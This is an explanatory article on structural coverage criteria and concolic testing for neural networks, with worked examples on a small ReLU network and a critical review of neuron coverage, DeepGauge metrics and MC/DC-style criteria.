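# Concolic testing and coverage criteria for deep and recurrent neural networks

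## Neural networks, software testing and what coverage measures

A coverage criterion for a neural network is a rule that determines which parts of the network's internal behaviour a set of tests has exercised. Engineers have applied such rules to ordinary software for decades, and aviation authorities expect them for flight-critical software. In 2017 researchers began to adapt the idea to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions. Concolic testing, which also comes from software engineering, produces tests for the parts not yet exercised by alternating between running a program on actual inputs and solving equations to find the next input to run.

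Between 2018 and 2021, groups at Oxford, Liverpool and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), with colleagues elsewhere, built two tools on these ideas. DeepConcolic tests feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction, from input to output. TestRNN tests recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. Both tools are based on the assumption that testers are more likely to find a network's faults if they exercise more of its internal parts. That assumption is disputed, and judging it requires knowing what a coverage figure counts.

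### A network small enough to check by hand

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Numbers enter at the first layer, and each neuron in a later layer adds up the values of the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight, and then adds a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, and everything the network has learned sits in them. In the notation of Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, the l-th neuron of layer k, written $n_{k,l}$, first takes the value

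$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_h w_{k-1,h,l} \cdot v_{k-1,h}$$

where h runs over the neurons of the previous layer. Neurons in the hidden layers, those between input and output, then apply an activation function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$v_{k,l} = \max(u_{k,l},\, 0)$$

A neuron's value is u before ReLU and v after it. Output neurons have no ReLU. The network's label for an input is the index of the output neuron with the largest value.

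The example that Sun and colleagues use has two inputs and two hidden layers, layers 2 and 3, with three ReLU neurons each. All biases are zero, and the weights are

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 3 & -1 \\ -7 & 6 & 4 \\ 1 & -5 & 9 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows of each weight matrix correspond to sending neurons and the columns to receiving neurons. For the input (0, 1), the first input neuron contributes nothing, so layer 2 receives the second row of $W_1$, which gives u values of (1, −2, 1). ReLU turns these into v values of (1, 0, 1). Layer 3 therefore receives the sum of the first and third rows of $W_2$, which gives u values of (3, −2, 8) and v values of (3, 0, 8). The example has no weights between layer 3 and the two output neurons, so the output values can't be calculated.

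Four of the six hidden neurons are on for this input. The input's activation pattern records whether each neuron is on or off, and here it is on, off, on in both layer 2 and layer 3. A neuron counts as on when u and v are equal, so a value of exactly zero also counts as on. This convention matters because several of the worked examples in this literature have values of exactly zero.

Activation patterns matter because the network is linear as long as the pattern stays fixed. For every input $(x_1, x_2)$ with the same pattern as (0, 1), the u values of layer 3 are

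$$(7x_1 + 3x_2,\;\; 17x_1 - 2x_2,\;\; -13x_1 + 8x_2)$$

With the second input held at 1, no neuron switches until $x_1$ falls below −0.25, where $n_{2,1}$ turns off, or rises to 2/17 (about 0.118), where $n_{3,2}$ turns on. Past either point, the network computes a different linear function. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons has its own linear function, and six ReLU neurons allow at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns. In the lecture slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, which share their title with the 2018 paper, Xiaowei Huang puts the number above 2 to the power of 10,000 for networks of practical size. Visiting every pattern would amount to formally verifying the network. No test suite can do that, so a coverage criterion has to be coarser.

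### Tests, verdicts and adversarial examples

A test suite is a finite set of inputs for testing the network. Testers also need an oracle, a rule that decides whether each answer is right. For a program that sorts a list, the oracle can check that the output is in order. Nobody has a comparable specification of what a stop sign looks like, so the ideal oracle for an image classifier would be a person looking at every picture. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore define an error as an input on which the network and a human disagree.

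People cannot label inputs as fast as a tool can generate them, so researchers use the distance between inputs as a substitute for human labels. Given an input x that the network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is a second input that lies within a small distance of x, that a human would label the same way as x, and that the network labels differently. In one case from the survey, changing a single pixel makes a network classify a green traffic light as red. An automatic oracle omits the human judgement and assumes that an input close enough to x has the same correct label. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the version in DeepConcolic, which rejects a generated input that lies further than a chosen threshold from its starting point, and then compares the network's labels for the two inputs.

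Whether two inputs are close depends on how distance is measured. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single input value, while the $L_0$ distance is the number of values that changed. The inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5) are 0.5 apart by $L_\infty$ and 2 apart by $L_0$. An image with every pixel slightly brighter is near the original by $L_\infty$ but very far from it by $L_0$, so the choice of distance determines which errors a tool can report.

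This kind of oracle applies only to inputs very close to ones whose labels are already known, so it will not detect a network's misreading of an unfamiliar road scene. Huang and colleagues note that all the testing methods in their survey relate to robustness in this local sense. An alternative is to compare several networks trained for the same task and treat a disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach, which works further from the labelled data but requires a second network and cannot reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

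Coverage is a separate matter from the verdict. A coverage criterion turns a network into a list of test conditions, each of them one thing that a suite must exercise, such as activating a particular neuron. The coverage rate is the share of the list that the suite satisfies. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

$$M(R, T) = \frac{|\{r \in R : T \text{ satisfies } r\}|}{|R|}$$

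for a set R of test conditions and a test suite T. The oracle appears nowhere in this formula. A suite can reach 100% while the network gets every single answer wrong, and it can expose a serious fault at 5%. Sun and colleagues offer the rate as a proxy for confidence in the network's safety, which makes it a claim about how coverage and faults go together, and one that needs evidence of its own.

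### From statement coverage to MC/DC

The criteria for networks are modelled on older ones for program code. The simplest of these is statement coverage, which requires every executable statement to run at least once. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA publication, shows how weak this criterion is with a two-line program. The first line divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is zero. The second adds 1 to z if z is now 2 or y is greater than 1. The single test x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs every statement, because it meets both conditions in the first line and the division leaves z at 2, which triggers the addition. If the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same test would run the same statements and produce the same result. A test can therefore achieve 100% statement coverage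 without revealing a logical error in a line it has executed.

Stronger criteria cover the logic within a program's decisions. A decision is the whole true-or-false expression that controls which path the program takes, and a condition is one of the elementary comparisons in it. One criterion requires a decision such as "A or B" to come out both true and false. A test with A true and B false and another with both false satisfy it, but B is false in both, so they don't show whether changing B affects the result. A stricter criterion also requires each condition to take both values. Testing "both true" and "both false" is then enough, but these two tests cannot distinguish "A or B" from "A and B".

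Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap by demanding that each condition affect the outcome independently: somewhere in the suite, a change in that condition alone must flip the decision. Sun and colleagues illustrate it in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4). Four tests are enough, here with sample values for the three variables:

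| Test | a, b, c | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 4 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | 5, 1, 0 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | false | true | true | true |

Only a > 3 changes between tests 2 and 3, and the decision flips, so this pair isolates the effect of a > 3. Tests 3 and 4 isolate b = 0 in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate c ≠ 4. Tests 1 and 2 alone give every condition and the decision both values, but all three conditions change between them, so a tester cannot tell which one flipped the decision.

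MC/DC is attractive because it can take far fewer tests than trying every combination of conditions. For a decision with n conditions, it generally needs at least n + 1 tests rather than 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an inventory of the logic in five airborne units from 1995. Most expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing all combinations of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years.

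DO-178C, the aviation software guidance from the US standards body RTCA, grades software by the worst effect that a malfunction could have on the aircraft. MC/DC is an objective only at level A, the top grade, which is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Decision coverage applies at levels A and B, and statement coverage at levels A to C. Hayhurst and colleagues took these assignments from the previous edition, DO-178B. The 2011 edition kept them because it was an update rather than a rewrite, as Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate '78*. DO-178C is not law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one means of showing compliance in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). An applicant who chooses it must meet every objective for the level in question. The coverage analysis serves only to reveal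 code that tests written from the requirements never reached. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a survey in which many developers thought MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Concolic testing of an ordinary program

Knowing that a suite has missed a branch is one thing, and finding an input that reaches it is another. Consider a program with two whole-number inputs:

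```
def check(x, y):
    if y == 3*x + 7:
        if x > 100:
            fail()
```

For any given x, exactly one value of y passes the first comparison. A random 32-bit y has about a one in four billion chance of being that value, so random testing will in practice never get past the first line. Symbolic execution instead treats x and y as unknowns, writes the conditions along a path through the program as a formula, and gives the formula to a constraint solver, which searches for values that make it true. This method is exact, but larger programs produce larger formulas, which slow the solver down.

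Concolic testing (the word blends "concrete" and "symbolic") uses each method where it takes little computation. DART and CUTE, two tools for C programs from 2005, established it. On the program above, a first run with x = 0, y = 0 fails the first comparison, and the tool records the condition that held, y ≠ 3x + 7. It reverses that condition and uses the solver to find an input with y = 3x + 7, say x = 0, y = 7. This second run passes the first comparison and fails the second, giving the conditions y = 3x + 7 and x ≤ 100. The tool keeps the first condition, reverses the second and runs the solver again. The solver finds x = 101, y = 310, and the third run reaches the failure.

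If the two comparisons and the call to fail() count as three statements, coverage rises from one third to two thirds to 100% in three runs. In a program this small, the next condition to reverse is always obvious. Real programs have thousands of unexplored branches, and Sun and colleagues write in the concolic paper that the heuristic for choosing among them is the key factor in how well the method performs.

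They justify applying the method to networks by comparing an activation pattern to an execution path. An image classifier has tens of thousands of input values, which makes random search ineffective, and it has far too many activation patterns for symbolic analysis to go through them all. A concrete run picks out one pattern, within which the network is linear, and solvers handle linear problems well.

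### Why code coverage says almost nothing about a network

A neural network is also a program, and one could simply measure the coverage of its code. Huang's slides write that code out. With the indices tidied up, the whole calculation for a hidden neuron is this:

```
u = b[k][l]
for h in previous_layer:
    u = u + w[k-1][h][l] * v[k-1][h]
v[k][l] = 0
if u > 0:
    v[k][l] = u
```

With the input (0, 1) from the running example, the fragment runs six times, once for each hidden neuron. Its final line runs for the four neurons with positive values and not for the two at −2. The input therefore executes every statement and makes the comparison u > 0 both true and false. Since that comparison is a single condition, this one test of a toy network also satisfies MC/DC, the most demanding code criterion in aviation.

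The same would be true of almost any weights. If the trained weights were replaced with random ones, the code would be identical but the network would be useless. The branches in `check` show what the programmer intended, and a branch that no test has taken is behaviour that no test has exercised. In the network, the branches are one ReLU comparison repeated many times, and the distinctions that matter are in the tables `w` and `b`, which a code coverage tool treats as data.

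Pei and colleagues compared code coverage with neuron coverage on 15 networks for five tasks: handwritten digit recognition, photograph classification, car steering, and two kinds of malware detection. Running ten randomly chosen test inputs through each network executed 100% of its Python code in all 15 cases, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. They counted a neuron as activated if its output, rescaled where necessary to lie between 0 and 1, exceeded 0.75. On the same ten inputs, neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% for one of the photograph classifiers to 33.1% for one of the digit networks.

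Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure than code coverage of how thorough a test suite is. Their experiment supports this only in part. It shows that code coverage is useless here, because it reaches its maximum after one input and so cannot distinguish a careful suite from a careless one. Neuron coverage at least leaves room for a difference, but a low value is not informative in itself. The value also depends heavily on the 0.75 threshold, and they found that fewer neurons count as covered as the threshold rises. The comparison does not test whether the uncovered neurons have anything to do with undiscovered errors.

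### The people behind the tools

DeepXplore came from Columbia and Lehigh universities in the United States, while the work on MC/DC and concolic testing was British. Youcheng Sun and Daniel Kroening, both then at Oxford, and Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool wrote *Testing Deep Neural Networks* with James Sharp, Matthew Hill and Rob Ashmore of Dstl. The same six people presented the software in *DeepConcolic* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019). Sun, Kroening and Huang developed the concolic method itself with Min Wu, Wenjie Ruan and Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford, and with no co-author from Dstl.

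Wei Huang and Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool wrote the tool paper, *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), with Sun, who had moved to Queen's University Belfast, and Sharp of Dstl. Xingyu Zhao, Ruan and Jie Meng joined them for the longer journal article, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2021). Neither Kwiatkowska nor Kroening is an author of either paper. Xiaowei Huang led the wider programme, which Dstl funded from the summer of 2018. The Ministry of Defence part-sponsored the tool paper, which carries a notice that its contents do not represent the ministry's views or policy. Dstl's involvement is therefore evidence that a defence laboratory is interested in the methods, but not that the ministry has accepted a coverage figure as proof that a network is safe.

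## Neuron coverage and the criteria derived from it

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates, in *DeepXplore*. The tester picks a threshold t, and a neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds t. For a test suite T and a set N of neurons, the rate is

$$NC(T, t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\; out(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

where out(n, x) is the value of neuron n on input x, after ReLU. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula in this form. The version printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" in place of "there is an x", which contradicts the paper's own text. It would count only the neurons that every test activates, so adding tests could never raise the figure.

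### Two tests for 100%

In the running example, the input (0, 1) produces outputs of (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 8) in the two hidden layers, so it covers 67% of the neurons at a threshold of zero. The input (0, −1) gives layer 2 u values of (−1, 2, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 2, 0). Layer 3 therefore receives (−14, 12, 8), which is twice the second row of $W_2$, and outputs (0, 12, 8). This input activates $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{3,2}$, the two neurons the first input did not, so the two tests together reach 100% coverage.

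Nobody had to label either input to get this figure, and the example network, which has no output weights, doesn't even assign labels itself.

Coverage depends on the threshold and on whether outputs are rescaled. At t = 1 the same two tests cover 67%, because $n_{2,1}$ and $n_{2,3}$ never exceed 1, and at t = 5 they cover 33%. Where layers had different output ranges, Pei and colleagues subtracted a layer's smallest output from each of its outputs and divided by the layer's range. For the test (0, 1), this changes the layer 3 outputs from (3, 0, 8) to (0.375, 0, 1). At Pei and colleagues' threshold of 0.75, coverage is 83%, because $n_{3,1}$ no longer counts. Its original output of 3 is small relative to the layer's largest output of 8.

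Neuron coverage can depend on whether a neuron at exactly zero counts as on. Sun and colleagues count it as on, so the single input (0, 0), which sets every neuron in their example to zero, achieves 100% coverage. The same input achieves 0% under the strict inequality in *DeepXplore*.

### The case for neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues compared neurons to program statements, since each transforms the outputs of earlier ones. Tests can't reveal a bug in a statement they never run, and they might similarly miss a faulty rule in a network if they never activate the neurons that encode it. The analogy depends on each neuron tending to detect its own feature of the input, independently of the others.

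One example used to illustrate neuron coverage is a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, and that has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. If the network mistakes a clown for a car, ordinary testing will rarely reveal the error, because few pictures contain a red nose. But the example also shows a weakness of neuron coverage, which counts neurons one at a time. A picture of a face and a picture of a red car together cover both neurons without testing the clown.

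DeepXplore also reports an experiment in support of neuron coverage, which ran 200 pairs of handwritten digits through LeNet-5, a classifier with 268 neurons by the paper's count. Each image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 activated neurons, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits. A test suite with more kinds of digit will therefore tend to cover more neurons, which is some evidence that neuron coverage reflects the variety of the inputs.

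In another experiment, Pei and colleagues generated test images with and without neuron coverage as a goal, in three runs. Including the goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and produced images further from their starting images. The researchers used this distance to measure diversity, but it is a loose measure, since two images can both be far from their starting images and close to each other. The number of inputs on which the networks disagreed fell in every run, from 871 to 776 in the first. The researchers preferred the smaller, more varied set because many disagreements can share one root cause.

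### Criteria based on the training set

A neuron that outputs 0.1 and one that outputs 50 both count as activated at a threshold of zero. To make finer distinctions, *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) records each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training set, $low_n$ and $high_n$. It defines criteria for outputs inside this range and for outputs outside it, because Ma and colleagues expected faults in both.

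**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides the range of each neuron into k equal sections, $S^n_1$ to $S^n_k$, and counts the sections that the suite reaches:

$$KMNC(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \exists x \in T,\; out(n, x) \in S^n_i\}|}{k \cdot |N|}$$

K-multisection neuron coverage is higher when a test suite drives neurons through more of their training range. Suppose that every hidden neuron in the running example ranged from 0 to 10 during training. With k = 4 sections per neuron, the two tests reach 7 of the 24 sections, or 29%. With k = 1,000, they reach 10 of 6,000, or 0.2%.

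A single test can reach at most one section per neuron, so the rate cannot exceed the number of tests divided by k. That limit affects the published figures. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Ma and colleagues measured 70.4% for the LeNet-4 network with k = 1,000 and 39.7% with k = 10,000. For ImageNet, a large set of photographs, they used 5,000 images, so with k = 10,000 no network could have scored above 50%, and VGG-19 scored 13.5%.

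**Neuron boundary coverage** rewards values that the training set never produced. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above $high_n$, and L the set that some test pushes below $low_n$, then

$$NBC(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|}$$

**Strong neuron activation coverage** looks only at the upper side:

$$SNAC(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

Ma and colleagues singled out high values because interpretability research had suggested that unusually active neurons might carry useful patterns. In the running example, only $n_{3,2}$ leaves its assumed range, with an output of 12. Boundary coverage is therefore 1 in 12 and strong activation coverage 1 in 6. No test could cross the lower boundaries, because ReLU outputs are never below zero. If every neuron has a lower bound of zero, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%. The companion website for *DeepGauge* suggests that ReLU is the reason lower boundaries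 were generally harder to cross.

The bounds depend on the most extreme training images. For a given network, adding training images to the profile can only widen a neuron's range, which makes the boundary conditions harder to meet. Ma and colleagues also tried moving both bounds outwards by half a standard deviation of the neuron's training outputs. This reduced boundary coverage on LeNet-4 from 9.1% to 0.7% with the same network and tests.

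**Top-k neuron coverage** compares neurons within a layer. With $top_k(x, i)$ for the k most active neurons of layer i on input x, and l for the number of layers,

$$TKNC(T, k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{1 \le i \le l} top_k(x, i)\right|}{|N|}$$

Top-k neuron coverage is higher when different tests make different neurons the most active in their layer. With k = 1, the two tests cover $n_{3,3}$ and $n_{3,2}$ in layer 3 but miss $n_{3,1}$. With k = 2, they cover the whole layer. With k = 3, any single test covers it because the layer has only three neurons. On LeNet-5, the MNIST test images covered 49.3% of neurons with k = 1 and 72.4% with k = 3.

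Ma and colleagues also recorded the k most active neurons in every layer for each input and counted the distinct combinations across all layers. On both ImageNet networks, 5,000 images produced 4,999 combinations even with k = 1, so the count measured little more than the size of the test suite.

To show that the criteria relate to faults, they added adversarial examples to the original test images and measured coverage again. With one method of generating them, strong activation coverage on LeNet-4 rose from 13.5% to 27.7%. But the enlarged suites had twice as many tests, and adding tests can never lower coverage. A fair comparison would have added the same number of ordinary images.

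### How fast neuron coverage rises

At a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that the complete MNIST test set covered 57.7% of LeNet-1, 76.4% of LeNet-4 and 83.6% of LeNet-5. The ten random images from their comparison with code coverage covered between 26% and 33%. Other results suggest that neuron coverage is easier to complete than these figures imply. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) credit Sun and colleagues with the finding that 25 random inputs come close to 100%. In Sekhon and Fleming's own experiments, two inputs were enough to cover LeNet-1 fully at a threshold of zero, and they still found misclassified inputs after coverage was complete.

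The threshold explains much of the gap. If a neuron exceeds the threshold on one input in ten, 25 random inputs will cover it with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. If it exceeds the threshold on one input in a thousand, the probability is 2.5%. With a threshold of zero, any positive output covers a ReLU neuron, and Sekhon and Fleming observed that most inputs activate all the neurons of LeNet-1. With a threshold of 0.75 on rescaled outputs, a neuron's output has to come close to that of the most active neuron in its layer, which rarely happens for many neurons.

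Architecture also accounts for some of the variation in neuron coverage. At a threshold of 0.75, the full test set of PDF files covered 100% of the neurons in the malware detectors that Pei and colleagues tested, while no digit-recognition network exceeded 83.6%. A coverage rate is therefore of little use without the threshold and network it was measured on.

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured these effects side by side. Two of the authors worked at NASA's Ames research centre, and another was Youcheng Sun, who had co-developed the MC/DC criteria for networks. Their tool, DNNCov, calculates several criteria for the same network and suite. They applied it to three digit classifiers, to ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs, and to TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to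 the centre line of a runway. With the standard test sets, they obtained these rates:

| Criterion (%) | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | 31.0 | 63.8 | 74.0 | 99.2 | 61.8 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
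| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.2 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Strong activation | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

ResNet20 has the highest neuron coverage of the five at t = 0.5 and the lowest at t = 0.75, so the ranking of networks depends on the threshold. The rates also differ between studies. For LeNet-1 at t = 0.75, Pei and colleagues measured 57.7% and Usman and colleagues measured 23.8% on the same test images. The two groups used different code and separately trained networks, and Usman and colleagues' network was less accurate.

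The study's top-k figure for LeNet-1 falls from 88.6% at k = 10 to 1% at k = 1,000. Under the definition in *DeepGauge*, the figure cannot fall as k grows, because a neuron among the ten most active is also among the thousand most active. DNNCov's top-k figure must therefore measure something else.

Usman and colleagues suggest that TinyTaxiNet's low coverage rates may mean that its simulator-generated test set has not exercised the network enough. About a third of the network's neurons never rose above zero on the 7,386 test images, but some of them might never do so on any runway image. Usman and colleagues note, when discussing another network, that a neuron no test covers may be unnecessary. A coverage rate alone therefore cannot show whether the tests are inadequate or the uncovered neurons have no use.

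On LeNet-5, a tenth of the test set reached the maximum neuron coverage, while k-multisection and boundary coverage rose more gradually. Usman and colleagues also varied the number of different digits in the test suites for another digit classifier. At a threshold of zero, 800 images of a single digit gave 100% neuron coverage, so adding the other nine digits could not raise it. At higher thresholds, neuron coverage rose with the number of different digits.

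They then replaced up to 10% of a clean suite of 1,000 images with adversarial examples. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 88.5%, but neuron coverage barely changed at three of the four thresholds. When they instead added images with a hidden trigger, a white square that a tampered network had been trained to classify as a 7, neuron coverage did not increase at any threshold. K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage increased in both experiments. The boundary criteria count values that the training set never produced, so the increase shows that the images were unusual for the network, though it may still label such images correctly.

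### One test for every activation pattern

At the opposite extreme from neuron coverage is safety coverage, which requires one test for every activation pattern. In the definition of Sun and colleagues, the inputs that share a pattern form a region, and the rate is the share of regions that contain a test:

$$M_S(T) = \frac{|\{r \in Rec : \exists x \in T,\; x \in r\}|}{|Rec|}$$

where Rec is the set of regions. Not all of the 64 conceivable patterns can occur in the running example. Because the biases are zero, multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its pattern, so only the direction from the origin matters. A full turn around the origin passes through 12 patterns, and the input (0, 0), which turns every neuron on, adds a thirteenth. The two tests that gave 100% neuron coverage therefore give 2 out of 13, or 15%, safety coverage.

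Each additional neuron can double the number of patterns. The smallest of the ten digit classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested has 152 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2¹⁵², or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, patterns. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2019 journal version of their paper, Sun, Huang and colleagues treat neuron coverage as too weak, because a few training images can complete it, and safety coverage as too strong, because completing it is computationally intractable. They designed their own criteria to lie between the two.

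### What "weaker than" means

Sun and colleagues arrange the criteria in an order. A criterion $M_1$ is weaker than $M_2$ if, for every test suite T,

$$M_1(T) < 1 \;\Rightarrow\; M_2(T) < 1$$

One criterion is weaker than another if any suite that completes the stronger one must also complete the weaker one. Neuron coverage is weaker than k-multisection coverage, provided that every neuron was active at least once in training, because a suite that reaches every section of a neuron's range must reach the top one, where the neuron is on. Neuron coverage is also weaker than SS coverage, one of the criteria modelled on MC/DC, and SS coverage is weaker than safety coverage.

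The order applies only to complete coverage. Below 100%, two criteria can rank the same suites in opposite ways. In the running example, the five inputs (2, 1), (1, 1.3), (1, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) produce five different patterns but never activate $n_{2,2}$. They score 83% on neuron coverage and 38% on safety coverage, while the original two tests score 100% and 15%. In practice, nearly all suites score below 100% on the demanding criteria, so the order does not help to compare them.

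Showing that one coverage criterion is stronger than another does not show that it finds more faults. Sun and colleagues argue that their criteria require more tests than neuron coverage and can therefore lead to more intensive testing. But adding any condition to a criterion makes it stronger, even if the condition is pointless. Neuron coverage plus a requirement that at least one test image be entirely black is stronger than neuron coverage alone, but nobody would expect it to find more errors. A stronger criterion may also expose more faults only because it takes more tests to complete, and the same number of random tests might do as well. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on this kind of testing and listed the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

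## Criteria modelled on MC/DC

A test suite can achieve full neuron coverage without showing that any neuron influences another. Sun and colleagues therefore designed criteria for pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. They modelled the criteria on MC/DC, which requires tests of program code to show that each condition independently affects its decision.

### Neurons as decisions and conditions

In the analogy of Sun and colleagues, each neuron in layer k + 1 is a decision, and the neurons in layer k are its conditions. A decision in a program combines several truth values into one. A neuron combines the outputs of the previous layer into one sum, which determines whether it is on or off. In the running example, the decision neuron $n_{3,1}$ has three condition neurons, and its value before ReLU is

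$$u_{3,1} = 2v_{2,1} - 7v_{2,2} + v_{2,3}$$

The analogy is based on the idea that neurons in deeper layers represent more complex attributes of the input. Sun and colleagues want tests to exercise both the presence of each attribute and the effect of simpler attributes on more complex ones.

A truth value can change in only one way, but a neuron's value can change by any amount. The criteria therefore use two kinds of change. A neuron changes sign between inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ if it is on for one and off for the other. "Sign" here has a special meaning, which follows the convention that a value of exactly zero counts as on:

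$$sign(n, x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } u[x] = v[x] \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A neuron changes value between two inputs if a value function g returns "true" for them. The tester chooses g to express the developer's view of what counts as a significant change. It might require $|u[x_1] - u[x_2]|$ to be at least a number d, or one value to be more than d times the other. It can also depend only on the second input, requiring $u[x_2]$ to exceed d. Huang and colleagues explain in their survey that requiring a sign change is sometimes too restrictive, and that value changes compensate for this.

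### The four criteria

Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria. The first letter of each name refers to the condition neuron and the second to the decision neuron, with S for sign and V for value. Two tests cover a pair of neurons if they meet all the requirements in the criterion's row:

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
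| SS | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| VS | changes value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| SV | changes sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps its sign |
| VV | changes value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps its sign |

Each pair of neurons is one test condition, and a suite satisfies it if any two of its tests cover the pair.

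Sun and colleagues illustrate the criteria with six inputs to the example network, which produce these values before ReLU:

| Neuron | (0.1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_{2,1}$ | 0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| $n_{2,2}$ | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| $n_{2,3}$ | −0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| $n_{3,1}$ | 0.8 | −14 | 3 | 1 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
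| $n_{3,2}$ | 1.2 | 12 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| $n_{3,3}$ | −0.4 | 8 | 8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

**SS coverage.** When the input changes from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), $n_{2,1}$ turns off. The other two neurons in layer 2 keep their signs, because $n_{2,2}$ counts as on at zero. In layer 3, $n_{3,1}$ turns off and $n_{3,3}$ turns on, so the two inputs cover the pairs ($n_{2,1}$, $n_{3,1}$) and ($n_{2,1}$, $n_{3,3}$).

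**VS coverage.** When the input changes from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.1), no neuron in layer 2 changes sign, but $n_{3,3}$ turns off. If the value function requires a change of at least 0.5, $n_{2,1}$ qualifies because it falls from 1 to 0.5, and the two inputs cover the pair ($n_{2,1}$, $n_{3,3}$).

Between the inputs (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), $n_{2,1}$ turns on and the other neurons in layer 2 keep their signs. The decision neuron $n_{3,2}$ stays on, but its value falls from 12 to 2.1, a factor of 5.7. If this change is significant under the value function, the inputs satisfy **SV coverage** for the pair ($n_{2,1}$, $n_{3,2}$). For these inputs, the paper's table also wrongly marks a sign change on $n_{3,3}$, whose values, 8 and 0.5, are both positive.

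**VV coverage.** Layer 2 again keeps all its signs between inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), while $n_{3,3}$ falls from 8 to 2.7, a factor of almost 3. Sun and colleagues say these inputs can cover the pairs of $n_{3,3}$ with all three condition neurons, depending on the value functions. But $n_{2,2}$, one of the three, is off for both inputs. Its value before ReLU moves from −2 to −1, while its output stays at zero, so it cannot have affected $n_{3,3}$. The paper's sample value functions for single neurons compare values before ReLU, so they can detect changes that never reach the next layer.

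The two tests that gave 100% neuron coverage, (0, 1) and (0, −1), cover none of the nine pairs between layers 2 and 3 under any of the four criteria. All three neurons in layer 2 change sign between the two tests, and every criterion allows at most one to do so.

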